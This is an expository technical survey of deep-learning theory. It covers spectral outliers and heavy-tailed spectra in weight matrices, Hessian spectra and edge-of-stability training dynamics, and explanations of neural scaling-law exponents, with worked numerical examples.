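Suppose that training adds a single pattern to the random matrix. Divide the example matrix by √4,000, so that its singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and add θuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and θ is the strength of the pattern. If θ is below c^(1/4), or 0.71, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk and its vector says nothing about u. Above that threshold, one singular value separates from the bulk:

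| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap of its vector with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 |

This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after the mathematicians who established it for covariance matrices in 2005. The table's values are for infinitely large matrices, but *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) found that the overlap formula is already accurate to about 0.001 for 100 by 200 matrices.

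A pattern can stand out even when it changes each weight very little. At θ = 1, the typical change is about 3% of the typical weight. The pattern is visible because all four million changes fit it, whereas the random weights don't.

Nishikawa and colleagues counted the singular values above the noise in several small networks. In a layer with 512 singular values, about 20 were above the noise after training on MNIST and about 100 after training on the harder CIFAR-10. In the largest layer of their AlexNet, only 10 or 11 of the 4,096 singular values were above the noise on either dataset.

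These counts describe the end of training. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) shows that an outlier can also appear during training and then disappear. The model is a single matrix that learns a one-direction target of strength θ from noisy examples. The inputs vary ten times less in half of their directions (the weak ones) than in the other half (the strong ones), and gradient descent learns the weak directions 100 times more slowly. At time 5, training is 99% complete in the strong directions and 5% complete in the weak ones.

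The target first appears as an outlier, through the strong directions. Training then fits the noise in the weak directions. The inputs there are small, so fitting the noise takes large weights, which widen the bulk until it absorbs the outlier. In simulations, a weak target never produces an outlier, a strong one produces a permanent outlier, and one of intermediate strength produces a temporary outlier. The temporary outlier's vector matches the target best before the outlier disappears, so stopping early recovers a target that full training would hide. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, temporary outliers do not occur.

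Coeurdoux and colleagues prove a formula for when an outlier exists, but it is a conjecture that these three cases are the only ones. The model is also linear, though when they trained a two-layer nonlinear network on the same data, outliers appeared and disappeared in both layers at about the same times.

In a small attention model, the outliers of the value matrix matched the target for a while, as expected. The key matrix also developed outliers, but their vectors overlapped with the target no more than a random vector would. An outlier therefore shows that a matrix has changed in a non-random way, but only the outlier's vector can show whether the change is related to the target.

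### Heavy-tailed self-regularization

In many large networks, the eigenvalues of WᵀW thin out gradually, with no clear boundary between noise and signal, rather than forming a bulk with a few outliers. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found this in AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large model they examined. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, a weight matrix starts out random. During training, a few eigenvalues leave the bulk, then the bulk decays, and then the whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. The theory also includes a pathological phase after these, in which a few huge eigenvalues dominate and the rest of the matrix collapses.

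Martin and Mahoney moved a small version of AlexNet from the random phase to the heavy-tailed one by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2, and its test accuracy rose along the way. They conjectured that all large, well-optimized networks have heavy-tailed spectra. They describe such matrices as falling outside the Gaussian universality class and behaving like random matrices with heavy-tailed entries.

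The theory summarizes each layer by an exponent α, defined by

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) between λ_min and λ_max.

Software picks the λ_min that gives the best fit and then estimates α. In an ideal, unbounded tail, one in 1,000 eigenvalues is more than ten times λ_min when α = 4, compared with one in ten when α = 2. The theory predicts that better models have a smaller α, and so a heavier tail.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of published models without training or test data. Their main metric multiplies each layer's α by log λ_max and averages over layers. In four series of image classifiers, its ranking of the models almost exactly matched their ranking by reported accuracy. But the series were small, with 4, 5, 6 and 19 models. The average of log λ_max alone did slightly better in two of them, while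 including α improved the prediction in the other two, both ResNet series. The plain average of α did less well when models differed in depth, but it was useful for identifying poorly trained models.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, replaced the rule that smaller α is better with a preferred value, α = 2. They associate this value with ideal learning and place the boundary between generalization and overfitting there. They call their derivation semi-empirical because it combines a statistical-physics model of a student network learning from a teacher with spectra measured in real networks. They tested its assumptions on a three-layer network and report excellent agreement.

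### Is there a power law?

An exponent means little if the tail doesn't follow a power law, and Thamm and colleagues found that it usually doesn't. The local slope of a power-law tail on a logarithmic plot would level off at a constant value, but they saw no such plateau in most of their networks. They also ran formal tests on eight layers and rejected a power law in six. The fitting procedure still returned exponents between 2.07 and 2.51 for those six, well within the range that Martin and Mahoney had reported. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the exponent α is a heuristic for comparing spectra and not a genuine property of the tail. Nishikawa and colleagues also rejected a power law in the fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10.

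Defenders can reply that the theory never needed an exact power law. Martin and colleagues claimed one only over a limited range of eigenvalues, and argued that their metrics work whatever mechanism produces the tail. This is a good defense of α as a practical measurement, but it doesn't support the claim that α = 2 is a critical exponent marking a phase boundary, because a number that depends on the fitting range can hardly be universal.

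### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) try to give the spectral metrics a statistical basis in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. They divide a network into its features (the activations that reach the last layer) and the last layer's weights W. The marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian measure of how well the features suit the data, is the probability of the training targets given the features, averaged over all possible last-layer weights. The free energy is its negative logarithm, so lower is better.

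Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its targets exactly and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. W then contains everything the calculation needs to know about how the features relate to the targets. The remaining terms depend only on the dataset and cancel when one compares models trained on the same data. With m outputs, this leaves

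F = (r/2m) Σᵢ uᵢ − (1/2m) Σᵢ ln uᵢ + ½ ln(2π/r),

where the uᵢ are the m eigenvalues of WᵀW and r is the strength of the regularization. If r takes the value that minimizes F, the formula becomes a constant plus half the logarithm of the eigenvalues' ordinary mean divided by their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 1 and 1 the second part is zero, and for 4 and 0.25 it is 0.38.

At that setting, the free energy is lowest when all the matrix's eigenvalues are equal, the opposite of a heavy tail. The link to heavy tails requires the further assumption that the spectrum belongs to a particular family of distributions with adjustable tails. Under this assumption, Wilson and colleagues prove that for a fixed r the free energy has a single minimum at an intermediate tail heaviness, so a tail can be too heavy as well as too light. The distributions in this family eventually fall off exponentially,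 so the result doesn't depend on resolving the dispute over power laws.

The earlier metrics worked best within one family of models and may have mostly tracked size or depth. Across many convolutional classifiers of different designs, the free energy had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.71, much stronger than that of the older metrics. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, but these results are weak evidence because random rankings of six models would do at least as well about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, so size alone might predict accuracy just as well.

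The derivation doesn't fit language models well either. It assumes regression and an exact fit to the training data, but Wilson and colleagues note that language models often don't reach zero loss. These models also have more outputs than features, so they need a second version of the formula, whose values aren't strictly comparable between models with different numbers of features. The metric showed no correlation with accuracy for vision transformers, or for networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) before the last layer, and the older metrics did just as poorly on both.

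During a single training run, the correlation between the free energy and the test error was between 0.93 and 0.99. But Wilson and colleagues got these figures by setting r using the epoch with the lowest test error. When they chose r at each epoch from the weights alone, the correlation for image classifiers was poor. Engineers therefore can't yet use the metric to decide when to stop training without test data.

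### Accuracy and content

All these metrics use only eigenvalues, which don't determine what a matrix computes. Any weight matrix can be written as USVᵀ, where S contains the singular values and U and V contain the singular vectors. Replacing U and V with random rotations destroys what the network has learned but leaves α, the free energy and every spacing unchanged. The metrics can still correlate with accuracy across models trained in the usual way, but the correlation doesn't show which features those models use or where they fail.

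Martin and colleagues wanted to help people tell whether a finished model has been trained well when they receive it without its data. Researchers have also used layer-by-layer exponents to find undertrained layers and choose learning rates, and none of these uses requires knowing what a layer represents.

Recent work concerned with content has turned to the singular vectors. *Diffract* (2026), which studies language models adapted to new domains, compares the vectors of different models and fits random-matrix laws to their eigenvalues. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats α as only descriptive and relies mainly on the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of a vector's entries. For a vector of length 1, the ratio is 1 if a single entry is nonzero and 1/m if all m entries are equal, so it measures how concentrated a direction is.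 The paper alters such directions to test their effect on the model, but notes that this may not identify the smallest circuit responsible for the answer to any one prompt.

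## The Hessian spectrum and the edge of stability

A weight matrix's spectrum describes the network at one point in training. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes the surroundings of that point. If the weights move a small distance s in a direction v of length 1, the loss changes by about

s ∇L · v + ½ s² vᵀHv.

Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along its eigenvector, and the largest is the sharpness. For a network with a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, too many to store. But multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and such products are enough to estimate the spectrum.

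In many networks, most eigenvalues of the Hessian lie near zero and a few are much larger. During training, the largest one often rises to a value that depends only on the optimizer's settings.

### Two parts of the Hessian

For the squared loss and a network with a single output, differentiating twice gives

H = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇f(xⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ + (1/m) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇²f(xⱼ).

The first sum, the Gauss–Newton term, depends on how strongly each weight affects the output and has no negative eigenvalues. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the m × m matrix with entries Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)/m, so they give the same information about training speed as the NTK. The remainder contains the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights, multiplied by the network's errors, and it shrinks to zero as the errors do.

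The model f(x) = abx, with the single training example x = 1 and y = 1, illustrates both parts of the Hessian. The Gauss–Newton term has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, and the remainder has eigenvalues ±(ab − 1). Weights that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. The pairs a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both fit the example and give f(x) = x, but the sharpness is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

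### A bulk and a few outliers

Levent Sagun and colleagues studied the Hessians of small trained classifiers in 2016 and 2017. They found a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers, often as many as there were classes, as Papyan (2020) recounts in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues reported similar spectra for larger networks in 2019. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) confirmed the pattern in full-size image classifiers and found that the outliers came from the Hessian's Gauss–Newton term and most of the bulk came from the remainder.

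Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traced the outliers to the average gradients of the classes. A simplified example shows why these averages matter. Suppose there are 10 classes with 1,000 examples each, and every gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 shared by its class and a part of length 3 unique to the example, with all these parts perpendicular. The Gauss–Newton term then has ten eigenvalues of 0.1009 and 9,990 eigenvalues of 0.0009. The shared part makes up only a tenth of each gradient's squared length, but it adds up across the class's 1,000 examples. Papyan used averages of this kind to predict the sizes of real outliers without computing any eigenvalues.

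The outliers also depend on what the network has learned. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, they are fewer or smaller at the start of training and in networks deliberately trained to predict at random. But the number of outliers reflects the number of classes in the task, so two networks that tell cars from trucks by different features could have the same number.

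### Random matrices and symmetry

Random-matrix models, some of them developed from the spin-glass picture, treat the Hessian measured on a batch of data as a fixed matrix plus noise that shrinks as the batch grows. Outliers appear when an eigenvalue of the fixed matrix is large enough relative to the noise, as in the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. These models reproduce the broad shape of the spectrum and how it narrows as the batch grows.

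*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) lists three limitations of random matrix models. The same pattern of bulk and outliers occurs in networks far too small for a large-matrix limit to apply. Real spectra also contain smaller clusters between the bulk and the outliers, which the models miss. Finally, the models don't explain what determines the arrangement of eigenvalues at a particular trained network.

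Explanations based on the Gauss–Newton term are also incomplete. With one output, each example adds at most one direction to that term, so with a million weights and 10,000 examples, at least 990,000 of its eigenvalues are zero. This argument can't explain why the bulk near zero persists when there are more examples than weights. Class structure can't fully explain the outliers either, because a regression network with a single output and d input coordinates has no classes but can have on the order of d outliers.

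Arjevani's alternative starts from symmetry. For example, a 10 × 10 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else stays the same when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. This symmetry forces nine of its eigenvalues to be equal. Those nine are 0.5, and the tenth is 5.5. A small change to the entries breaks the symmetry and splits the nine equal eigenvalues into slightly different ones.

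In Arjevani's theory, a trained network lies near a more symmetric reference network whose Hessian has repeated eigenvalues. One worked example has two input coordinates, two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and two classes drawn from Gaussian clouds. Without the biases in the last layer, the nonzero eigenvalues form three pairs of equal values. Restoring the biases splits two of the pairs, including the largest, which becomes two separate outliers. For k Gaussian classes, an eigenvalue with k − 1 copies splits into k − 1 outliers, which is close to the number Sagun's group observed. Arjevani gets the extra symmetry needed for this result by combining the structure of the network's derivatives with symmetries of the data, because the usual symmetries of a network, such as swapping two hidden units, are not enough.

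This accounts for small cases that random-matrix theory can't handle. But the detailed analysis covers three-layer ReLU networks on artificial data, and the analysis of convolutional networks and transformers is still only a sketch. Whether a large network trained on real data is close enough to a symmetric reference remains open.

### The threshold 2/η

The second regularity concerns the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic along one direction, with curvature λ and its minimum at x*. A gradient step with learning rate η gives

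xₜ₊₁ − x* = (1 − ηλ)(xₜ − x*).

The error shrinks if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum but converges to it. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps the error is almost 14,000 times as large. With many weights, the error along each eigenvector follows the same equation, with that eigenvector's eigenvalue as λ, so whether training is stable depends on the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue.

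Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the threshold. With η = 0.01 and the common momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold is 380 for standard momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the sharpness usually doesn't stay below the threshold in real training. Textbook analyses of gradient descent assume that it does, because then every step lowers the loss.

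They trained networks on all the data at once, which removes the randomness of small batches, and measured the sharpness throughout training. The main experiments used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various nonlinearities, each trained with both the squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also trained a transformer on Wikipedia text, deep linear networks, and standard VGG and ResNet image classifiers on the full CIFAR-10.

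While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, a pattern called progressive sharpening. When it reached 2/η, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, as the quadratic predicts. In one network the loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over long stretches.

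Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run made the sharpness immediately start rising from 200 toward 300, because the old learning rate had kept it from growing further.

Training can avoid the edge of stability, but only slowly. In a VGG network trained with tiny steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while training with a rate of 0.16 took 329.

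Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it disappears in the lazy limit, where the Hessian barely changes. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that each model tends toward a particular sharpness, and that its sharpness rises only if it starts below that level and the learning rate allows it.

### How oscillations limit the sharpness

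A quadratic approximation can't explain why training survives at the edge, because its curvature never changes. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, therefore added the next term of the Taylor expansion. Write S for the sharpness, u for the top eigenvector and x for the displacement along it. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term causes the oscillation. It changes sign with x, so it cancels from one step to the next. The last term contains x², so it always has the same sign, and a step against the gradient also moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness.

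Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, the two quantities follow

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2),

where α = −∇L · ∇S measures progressive sharpening and β is the squared length of ∇S. Take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, and start at the threshold with x = 0.0001. The cycle has four stages:

1. The oscillation is too small to matter, and the sharpness rises from 200 by about 1 per step.
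2. Above 200 the oscillation grows, slowly at first. After about 30 steps the sharpness is near 230 and x has reached 0.01.
3. At that size the two forces on the sharpness balance. The oscillation keeps growing, and at x = 0.02 the sharpness already falls by 3 per step.
4. Within another ten steps the sharpness is back below 200. The oscillation now shrinks, and the cycle can begin again.

The same feedback occurs in predator-prey models. In the long run, it makes gradient descent approximately minimize the loss subject to the constraint that the sharpness is at most 2/η.

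Damian and colleagues proved that the true trajectory stays close to the predicted one for roughly 1/(η√α) steps. The theorem assumes that progressive sharpening occurs, that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, and that the higher derivatives are well behaved. In tests with the squared loss on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, the predictions closely matched the loss and the sharpness. Some runs with a logistic loss violated the assumptions and needed a generalized version of the predictions. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behavior and rigorously explains why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

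### Central flows

Later in training, several eigenvalues usually reach the threshold together, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following them by averaging over time. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². The averaged weights w then follow

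dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

The second term is a penalty on curvature that nobody put into the loss. Its strength isn't a free parameter, because only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η:

σ² = 2α/β.

In the numerical example, σ² is 0.0001, so the oscillation has a typical size of 0.01, the size at which the two forces balanced. The theory also predicts that the oscillation raises the average loss by σ²/η, or 0.01. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². If no eigenvalue has reached the threshold, the penalty is zero and the flow is ordinary continuous-time gradient descent.

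In experiments on six architectures, including a vision transformer, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and Mamba (a newer sequence model), the weights predicted by this central flow generally stayed close to those from real training through long runs. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of oscillations that look erratic from step to step. Without the curvature penalty, the predicted weights drifted steadily away from the real ones.

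The match gets worse at large learning rates, after very large spikes and with nonlinearities that have a kink, such as ReLU. It is also often worse for cross-entropy than for squared loss. The derivation is heuristic, and the experiments used small networks because the flow is expensive to compute. Even so, the accuracy is unusual for a theory of training, particularly one that uses no information about the architecture beyond the loss.

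### Cross-entropy, small batches and adaptive optimizers

With cross-entropy, the sharpness typically drops near the end of training. For two classes, the second derivative of this loss is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the Hessian shrinks as the network becomes confident. Meanwhile, the largest NTK eigenvalue keeps rising.

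Small batches change the threshold itself, because the curvature differs from batch to batch. Suppose that η = 0.01 and the curvature along some direction averages 150, safely below 200, but has a standard deviation of 100 across batches. Each step then multiplies the expected squared error by

(1 − 1.5)² + 0.01² × 100² = 1.25,

and training is unstable. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under stochastic gradient descent a different quantity settles at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness, and it is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The ordinary sharpness generally stays lower, which fits the long-standing observation that small batches lead to flatter solutions.

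Adaptive optimizers such as RMSProp and Adam rescale the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled problem. For RMSProp, the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian settles around 2, while the ordinary sharpness can behave differently.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues showed that in a simplified RMSProp with one step size for all weights, the actual step size at the edge of stability averages 2/S whatever the nominal learning rate is. A higher nominal rate instead strengthens the curvature penalty. This often slows training at first, but it leads to flatter regions where 2/S is larger, and training speeds up. When they removed the penalty from the flow, training was slower in the long run.

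### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Because the runs used random batches and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, no simple formula gives the stability threshold, so they measured it by simulation. Around each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and ran the optimizer on that at a range of learning rates. In one illustration, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, which meant the run was at the edge of stability.

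They first added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative curvature, because any negative eigenvalue makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate. The most negative eigenvalue was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

Most runs spent much of their time at the edge, but there were three kinds of exception:

- **Small batches.** Below a certain batch size, the simulation stayed bounded at every learning rate tested once the early phase of training was over. Across five datasets, this batch size was larger where training tolerated larger batches without a loss in quality.
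- **Learning-rate decay.** After a modest cut the sharpness could catch up again, as in the 2021 experiments. After a large one the run stayed stable until the end.
- **Excessive learning rates.** At a peak rate of 0.04, the measured threshold was only about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

Language-model training usually ends with a long decay of the learning rate, so a finished model may no longer be at the edge even if it spent most of its training there. The regularity is also looser in these models than in full-batch gradient descent, where the sharpness can be predicted from η alone. Here the threshold depends on batch noise and has to be measured.

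### Effects on what the network learns

Someone who measures a sharpness of 200 in a network at the edge of stability can infer that the learning rate was 0.01, but not whether the network classifies images or predicts text. The threshold carries even less information about learned features than the outliers do, since the number of outliers at least reflects the number of classes.

The constraint can still affect the result, because it rules out some weights that training could otherwise reach. In the model f(x) = abx, this makes no difference to behavior. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out a = 10 and b = 0.1, but a = b = 1 computes the same function. The constraint does affect the behavior of larger networks. In the central-flow experiments, the flow with the curvature penalty generally matched the real network's predictions, while the flow without it followed a different path through function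 space. Damian and colleagues also found that full-batch training generalized better at larger learning rates in one standard setting, though this doesn't show that lower sharpness was the cause.

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, provide the most direct evidence on which examples benefit. They trained a fully connected network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When a run reached the edge, they split it into two copies. One kept the same learning rate and the other used half of it, which took it off the edge until its sharpness had doubled. They compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps, so that shorter steps didn't put the slower copy at a disadvantage.

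They tracked four groups of 50 images each. The copy at the edge made faster progress on images they had altered to be far from the typical car or truck, and on typical images with the wrong label. It made slower progress on typical images with the right label and on ambiguous images near the boundary between the classes. This trade-off would not be visible in the total loss.

A group benefits if its gradient lines up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian and stays large. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the unusual images equally far but in random directions, their gradients no longer lined up and the advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradients of the unusual images shrank once the network had learned them, and only the mislabeled images still benefited. In a separate small model, coherent groups of unusual examples also produced hidden units that were rarely active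 but had large weights and fitted just that group. This hints that the edge of stability affects learned features as well as outputs.

The effect on new inputs is less certain. On the harder task of distinguishing cats from dogs, the ambiguous images dominated the top eigenvector, and the network at the edge resisted adversarial changes to such images better than the other copy. When the experimenters pushed the unusual images farther out, those dominated instead. The advantage in robustness then reversed, but the network at the edge did better on extreme test images. Each comparison used a single random seed. The trade-off between groups also appeared with other architectures and optimizers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be weak in language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

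## Whether scaling exponents depend on architecture or data

The total loss doesn't show trade-offs between groups of examples, but for language models it follows scaling laws regular enough that AI companies use them to plan their largest training runs. Theorists disagree about what determines how steeply the loss falls with scale.

### A law in parameters and data

The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

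where N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, trace it to work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2019. The scaling exponents are α and β, and the coefficients are A and B. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss.

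Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted this formula to a well-known set of training runs and got E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.82, 0.16 and 0.15, so the loss is 2.13. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.95. The total loss falls by only 8%, while the reducible part, the sum of the last two terms, falls by more than half.

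Published exponents have changed a good deal. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported 0.34 and 0.28 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a fit known as the Chinchilla law after the model they trained. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in the 2022 paper, found that the published formula fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and obtained exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37.

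Much of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 exponents comes from the irreducible loss, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is the true exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. If the exponent is 1/3 and 30% of the loss is reducible, the slope is 0.1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this explains the 2020 value of 0.095. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit to the Pythia models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

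Even for the same networks, the measured exponent can depend on how N, the number of parameters, is defined. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the computing budget, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. With ten times the computation, the best model would be 5.4 times as large under the first rule and 3.2 times as large under the second. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with one set of two-layer transformers. They got 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters and roughly equal growth of model and data when they included them. Their models ranged in width from 64 to 2,048. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the widest has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the narrowest if embeddings are excluded, but only about 60 times as many if they are included.

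### Exponents inherited from the data

The most common explanation is that the loss follows a power law because the data do. Lavie and colleagues call this a leading hypothesis, and it has several versions.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, suppose that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface in a space with many more dimensions. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the network is linear within each region, its error there grows as the square of the region's width, so the squared error grows as the fourth power and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 1/3 corresponds to d = 12, and an exponent of 0.076 to d ≈ 53.

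Another version of the argument starts from a spectrum. Suppose the k-th most important component of the target contributes k^(−1−a) to the loss until the model learns it, and a model with N parameters learns the first N components. The remaining loss is then about N^(−a)/a, so the exponent a, which comes from the data, also sets how fast loss falls with model size. Theorists have derived scaling laws of this kind for linear and kernel regression. The argument is looser for language, where the components might be skills or facts of decreasing frequency, but no one has identified them all.

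Neither version had produced an exponent for a real language model from measurements of real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attempt this for the data exponent, using two properties of text. Correlations between tokens n positions apart weaken as n^(−κ). The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its lower limit as n^(−γ). The derivation then takes three steps:

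1. An estimate of a correlation from D tokens has a sampling error of order 1/√D.
2. A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation at that distance exceeds the error. The usable context therefore grows as D^(1/(2κ)).
3. The uncertainty that remains with that much context sets the loss, so the reducible loss falls as D^(−γ/(2κ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the measured values are κ = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. A hundred times as much data reduces the sampling error tenfold, extends the usable context about 14-fold, and cuts the reducible loss to 43% of its former value. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The learning curves of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, trained from scratch on up to the full datasets, were largely consistent with these predictions.

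The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of context once there is enough data to detect the correlations. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Those methods should therefore have worse exponents and lie outside the universality class. Deep networks in the class would share an exponent on any given dataset but differ in their coefficients. Because the exponent changes with the dataset, the class has no single exponent, unlike the class of fluids and magnets near their critical points.

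This is the most specific prediction anyone has made from the data, but it has three weaknesses. First, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, because text is too varied to count long contexts directly. Several architectures gave similar values, which supports reading γ as a property of the text, but the prediction still depends partly on the networks it describes. Second, the usable context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can process more than 100,000. Third, Cagnetta and colleagues compared losses at different context lengths by rescaling the raw loss without subtracting its lower limit. If that limit is well above zero, the predicted and measured exponents could both be too low and still agree.

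### One-third from the softmax

Liu and Gore (2026), by contrast, argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that current language models share one fixed set of exponents, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. Their loss formula has separate terms for training time, width and depth.

The time term comes from the earlier work by Liu and colleagues. A language model ends with a softmax, which turns a score yᵢ for each possible token, its logit, into the probability e^(yᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(yⱼ). To be nearly certain of one token, the model needs large differences between logits. Liu and colleagues studied a single layer of weights with a softmax, trained to match a fixed layer of the same kind whose outputs are mostly near-certain. Suppose the trained weights already point in the right directions and only the size s of the logits still has to grow:

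1. The loss comes mainly from inputs on which the two largest logits are nearly tied. As s grows, the gaps between logits grow with it, so the share of near-ties shrinks as 1/s, and so does the loss.
2. The gradient that makes s grow is the slope of this loss, which shrinks as 1/s².
3. With τ for training time, weighted by the learning rate, ds/dτ is proportional to 1/s². Hence s³ grows in proportion to τ.
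4. The loss therefore falls as τ^(−1/3).

Halving the loss requires doubling s, which takes eight times as long. Vocabulary size and the distribution of the logits affect only the constant. The data need not contain a power law, but the distributions to be learned have to be peaked. When Liu and colleagues used flatter target distributions, the loss fell almost exponentially instead.

Next-token distributions in real text seem to fall in the peaked regime, which begins at a logit standard deviation of about 4.55. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the irreducible loss implies that the distributions have an average entropy of at most 1.69, and independent Gaussian logits would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to produce that. In the Pythia models, the reducible loss followed τ to a power close to −1/3, and subtracting a constant from each curve made the curves for different model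 sizes coincide. The OLMo models behaved similarly.

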